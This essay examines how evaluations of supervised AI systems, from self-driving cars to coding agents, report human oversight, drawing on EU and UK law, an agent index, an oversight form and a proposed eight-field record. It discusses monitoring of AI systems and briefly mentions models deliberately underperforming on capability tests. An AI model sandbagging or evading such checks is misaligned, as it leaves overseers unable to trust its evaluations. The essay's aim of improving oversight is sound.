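Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the physicians who did worse with GPT-4o's faulty suggestions had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy.

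Article 13 requires the maker to describe the oversight measures and state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. It doesn't expressly require the maker to say whether anyone was correcting the system when its accuracy was measured. A buyer could therefore receive instructions that describe human supervision but give an accuracy figure measured without it.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, object that the EU AI Act treats human oversight as effective without evidence and leaves standards bodies to work out what it means. But a law that covers both exam marking and border control can hardly set a single share of errors that overseers must catch.

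These duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Even then they won't apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules, or to an ordinary coding agent, which isn't high-risk.

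Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that needs a driver to watch the road therefore can't qualify as self-driving, however rarely it makes a mistake. Some self-driving features will need a person who can take over when the car signals them to. The Act calls this person the "user-in-charge" and generally gives them immunity from prosecution for how the car drives while the feature is on. Other features need nobody in charge in the car, and a licensed operator oversees the journey instead.

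The Act also lets ministers reserve marketing terms for cars the government has authorised as self-driving. Using a reserved term for any other car is an offence, and so is marketing likely to confuse people about whether a car can safely drive itself. A list of reserved terms would settle in advance many cases like the one in California, where the regulator had to argue about what buyers would understand by "Full Self-Driving Capability". Like the driving levels, the British rules define a person's role but don't measure how well people perform it.

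### What developers of agents disclose

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what developers had made public about 30 widely used agents by the end of 2025. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, including which actions need the user's approval and whether the user can stop it.

Developers had documented a way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others had no documented way, even though they act on their own. Ten agents give users a detailed record of their actions and reasoning, and six give a summary. Two of the five browser agents give users no way to intervene once a task has started. Developers disclosed less about testing. They had published no internal safety results for 25 agents, and only four agents had a safety document of their own rather than one about the underlying model.

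Most of this information is about what users can do. None of the 45 fields records how often users step in, and such a field would probably have been almost empty. Anthropic published its figures on approvals and interruptions in Claude Code only in February 2026, after the index's cut-off date. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and didn't test the agents, so some developers may keep better records than they publish. Developers gave substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 entries.

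### A form and a certificate

Manheim and Homewood want anyone who claims that a system is supervised to explain how. Their form has seven entries:

- the name of the supervision method
- when it operates and what type it is
- which risks it addresses
- what people do
- which conditions it depends on
- how it can fail
- how and when someone will review it

Companies can use the entry on conditions to see when an arrangement has stopped working and they have to reconsider it. In one example, a self-driving car relies on someone inside to take over when heavy rain blocks its view or a sensor fails. This no longer works if the car carries only children. Another car pulls over and waits for instructions, which assumes that somebody will notice if something is wrong. If a company uses that car for deliveries, there may be nobody inside to notice.

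Manheim and Homewood also suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation as a simple measure when nothing better exists. Suppose that in the invoice office, 32 of the program's 80 mistakes are on the large invoices that the busy clerk checks. Her coverage is 40%. If she notices 24 of the 32, her detection rate is 75%, and if she corrects all 24, remediation is 100%. The product is 30%, which is her catch rate. Separating the three factors shows the office what to improve. Perfect attention to the large invoices would catch 32 mistakes, while checking every invoice with her present care would catch 60.

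Manheim and Homewood argue that people can't meaningfully oversee AI-written changes to complex software in real time, because even its developers often don't understand what a change will affect. That seems too strong, since the users in Baumann and colleagues' data often corrected their agents, though perhaps not for hidden effects of this kind.

A company could complete all seven entries without measuring anything. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would add an outside check. A developer would give a third party, such as a government institute, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent never operates above a stated level of autonomy. The third party would run its own private tests before issuing a certificate. The certificate would cover one set of tools and one environment, so the developer would have to renew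 it after, for example, giving the agent a tool that can change a database.

A certificate would assure a buyer that an agent asks for approval when its developer says it does, but it wouldn't show whether users read the requests.

### A minimum record

Together, these documents cover most of what a reader needs to know about supervision. The table lists eight fields for any evaluation of a supervised system. Fields marked "source" appear in at least one of the documents, though sometimes only for medicine. None of the documents requires the fields marked "synthesis", which follow from the evidence on drivers, doctors and programmers.

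| Field | What to state | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Role and skill | Who supervised, and with what training and experience | Source: Vasey and colleagues, Liu and colleagues |
| View | What the supervisor could see, and when | Source: Vasey and colleagues |
| Power and time to act | What the supervisor could stop or change, and how long they had | Source: EU AI Act for power, Manheim and Homewood for time |
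| Permitted interventions | What help the rules of the test or the instructions allowed | Source: Liu and colleagues |
| Observed interventions | How often supervisors stepped in, how and why | Source: Vasey and colleagues, Feng and colleagues |
| Outcome without intervention | What would probably have happened if nobody had stepped in | Synthesis |
| Supervision time | Hours spent preparing, watching, reviewing and correcting | Synthesis |
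| Weaker regime | Results for the same system and tasks with less supervision | Synthesis |

**Role and skill.** A catch rate describes only the group of supervisors it was measured on. In Dratsch's experiment, when the suggested rating was wrong, very experienced radiologists still gave the correct one more than twice as often as inexperienced radiologists.

Vasey and colleagues suggest that an evaluation include an image of what users saw. For a coding agent, a picture of a typical approval request would show whether the request contained the code the user was approving or only the name of a script.

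Manheim and Homewood point out that supervision fails when harm arrives faster than a person can understand the problem and react. An evaluator should therefore state, in seconds or hours, how long supervisors have to act, and report the reaction times of the slowest supervisors as well as the average.

An evaluation should state which interventions the supervisor was permitted to make and which they actually made. Any difference between the two shows how far the supervision departed from what the maker specified. The evaluation should also report how many outputs the supervisor looked at, because twenty corrections in 1,000 outputs could come from someone who read all 1,000 or from someone who read 50. It should give the reasons for the interventions too, since not every intervention corrects a mistake.

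**Outcome without intervention** is the hardest field to fill in. Engineers can simulate what a car would have done, with the weaknesses described earlier. Evaluators of coding agents have an easier job because they can restore a project to the moment when the user interrupted, then let the agent continue several times in a sealed copy, though the agent may still depend on outside services that have changed. Doctors can't withhold treatment to see what happens, but a trial can record the system's answer before anyone reviews it, as ScreenTrustCAD did. Whatever the method, the evaluator should say in how many cases the outcome remained unclear.

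An evaluation should report supervision time, including time in which the supervisor watched and did nothing. Leaving out the watching time makes a system that needs constant attention look as cheap to run as one that needs a weekly check.

An evaluation should test the system under weaker supervision too, because a result under one regime doesn't show how much the supervisor mattered. The invoice program gets 992 payments right with a full check, 944 with a partial one and 920 with none, so an office that relaxes its checks will notice more errors. It would hardly notice a difference if the figures were 992, 990 and 988. Evaluators shouldn't try weaker supervision of a dangerous system on the public, but they can use a simulator, a closed track or a silent trial. If none of these is possible, they should say that the result holds only for the regime they tested.

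### A driving claim and a coding claim, rewritten

Tesla's February 2026 figures support the headline "Full Self-Driving has eight times fewer major collisions than the average driver". A full statement would look more like this:

In Tesla's February 2026 figures for North America, ordinary customers supervising Full Self-Driving had one major collision per 5.3 million miles, while customers who drove Teslas themselves, with active safety features, had one per 2.2 million miles. A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or similar restraint. It counts against Full Self-Driving if the system was active at any time in the five seconds before the collision. Tesla required the supervising customers to watch the road for the whole journey. They could brake or steer at any moment but might get no warning that they needed to. The comparison does not adjust for differences in roads, weather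 or drivers. The figures also do not show how attentive the supervising customers were, how often they took over, how many collisions they prevented, or how the car would do with a less attentive driver or none.

Tesla could probably fill one of the gaps in this statement by counting takeovers in the data its cars send. Filling the others would require simulation or close observation of drivers. The full statement is too long for an advertisement, but an advertisement could say "With a driver watching, 2.4 times fewer major collisions than Teslas that people drive themselves".

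The coding claim comes from METR's study of open-source maintainers. Its headline might be "AI agents solve 58% of real software problems". The full version:

> Agents using four Anthropic models and GPT-5, all released between mid-2024 and autumn 2025, worked on problem reports from three open-source projects. Each had one attempt, and nobody answered questions or commented on drafts. About 58% of the changes passed the original developers' tests. Four maintainers reviewing the finished work would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after adjusting for how often they reject human-written changes. These percentages don't account for review time. Nobody returned rejected changes to the agents, so the study does not show how many they could have fixed with a maintainer's comments.

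Nobody supervised these agents during the task, so less supervision isn't possible. It would be useful to also test them with more, such as a single round of comments, and to count the reviewer's time.

### Usefulness and dangerous abilities

Whether an evaluator may count the supervisor's help depends on the purpose of the claim. A company that sells the invoice program can fairly say that the program and a clerk together get 99.2% of payments right, as long as it states how much time the clerk spends checking. If checking every entry takes 25 hours a month and typing the invoices by hand takes 40, the customer saves 15 hours and can decide whether that is worth the price.

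The reverse problem arises when a developer claims that a model can't do something dangerous, such as break into a company's network. Testing the model alone makes this claim easier to support, because a criminal who uses the model will help it. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the model succeeds 90% of the time at each of four steps but always fails at the fifth. The model alone would never complete the attack, but a criminal who can do the fifth step and uses the model for the other four would succeed in about 66% of attempts.

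Feng and colleagues make a similar point about safety policies under which companies assess whether a model can complete a dangerous task by itself. If an agent fails alone but succeeds after a user clicks "approve" once, it is about as dangerous as an agent that needs no approval.

Help can also come from better software. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of security flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The 5% figure was accurate for the first test but far below what people could achieve with the model.

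Anyone who claims that a model lacks an ability should therefore describe the strongest help the testers gave it: their skill, their hours, the tools they built and the number of attempts. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers must be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. Developers can give testers an advantage by letting them use versions of the model without safety training, or by letting them train it further for the dangerous task. That advantage disappears if someone steals the model or the developer releases it for anyone to modify.

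Barnett and Thiergart argue that present methods can't establish an upper limit on what a model can do. They are right that such a limit can't be proved, since the next tool might always succeed where others failed. But months of failure by skilled people with good tools are still evidence, and a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to weigh it. Barnett and Thiergart accept in principle that thorough enough tests could assess the risk of people misusing a model. Giving the model more help during testing is a less reliable way to find its limits if it may be deliberately underperforming.

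### Objections to the record

A single autonomy level or record for each product would be too coarse. Staufer and colleagues found that one product can range from ordinary chat, in which the user directs each step, to "deep research", in which the agent works largely alone. They placed Claude Code anywhere from the first to the fourth of the five autonomy levels, depending on its settings. An evaluation should therefore include a separate record for each mode, along with the default setting and each mode's share of use. This is feasible because a company that can build the modes can also describe them. Feng and colleagues' certificates already apply to a particular set-up, and the British Act distinguishes between features that need a user-in-charge and those that don't.

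The effort required is a more serious problem. Feng and colleagues' method of increasing a user's help until an agent passes could take five rounds of testing, though they suggest starting at the level the tester expects. Somebody also has to check the records. *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* describes checking medical papers against reporting guidelines as time-intensive and hard to scale, and examines whether language models could do it. Most of the eight fields take little effort to fill in, however, because the evaluator already knows who supervised and what they could see, and software can log interventions automatically. Low-risk products may need very little reporting. Manheim and Homewood cite a text adventure game for which supervision is arguably unnecessary.

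Sampling can cut the cost of judging what would have happened without an intervention, but it works badly for rare events. If 2% of takeovers prevented a crash, an evaluator who examines 100 random takeovers has a 13% chance of finding none that did. A company that wants to remove the driver has to pay for a much larger sample. A small firm may be unable to afford one, and there is no cheap substitute. In that case, the firm should leave the field blank and not claim that its system is ready to run unsupervised.

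Publishing intervention counts can also make supervision worse. California's disengagement reports gave test drivers a reason to hesitate, and a software company could likewise discourage its staff from correcting an agent. Publishing the count alongside the harm, the reasons for intervening and the estimated outcomes without intervention weakens this incentive, because a driver who waits too long lowers the count but worsens another figure. Evaluators can also plant errors, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands, and report how many of them the supervisors catch. A supervisor who holds back would do badly on that test. But nobody can plant dangerous errors on public roads, and people who have seen several planted errors start watching for more. Where serious harm is rare, a company can reduce its interventions for years before the harm shows up in its record. Having someone outside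 the company collect the figures is probably the best protection, because it makes missed interventions harder to hide, though drivers would still be under pressure not to intervene.

General-purpose systems raise a problem that no form can solve, because the same model may draft a poem for a teenager, write code for an engineer and answer a nurse's question about a dose, each under different supervision. The developer can report results for the main uses, with human help ranging from none to expert, and state which uses it hasn't tested. Businesses that build products on the model can add their own records. But responsibility is often split between companies that each know only part of how the system is built and used. When a business builds an agent with HubSpot's tools, as Staufer and colleagues explain, HubSpot can't foresee every use and the business can't inspect the underlying model.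 A developer that releases a model for anyone to download generally can't supervise its use at all. For uses that nobody anticipated, a developer has no supervision to describe and can say only that it has no evidence about them.
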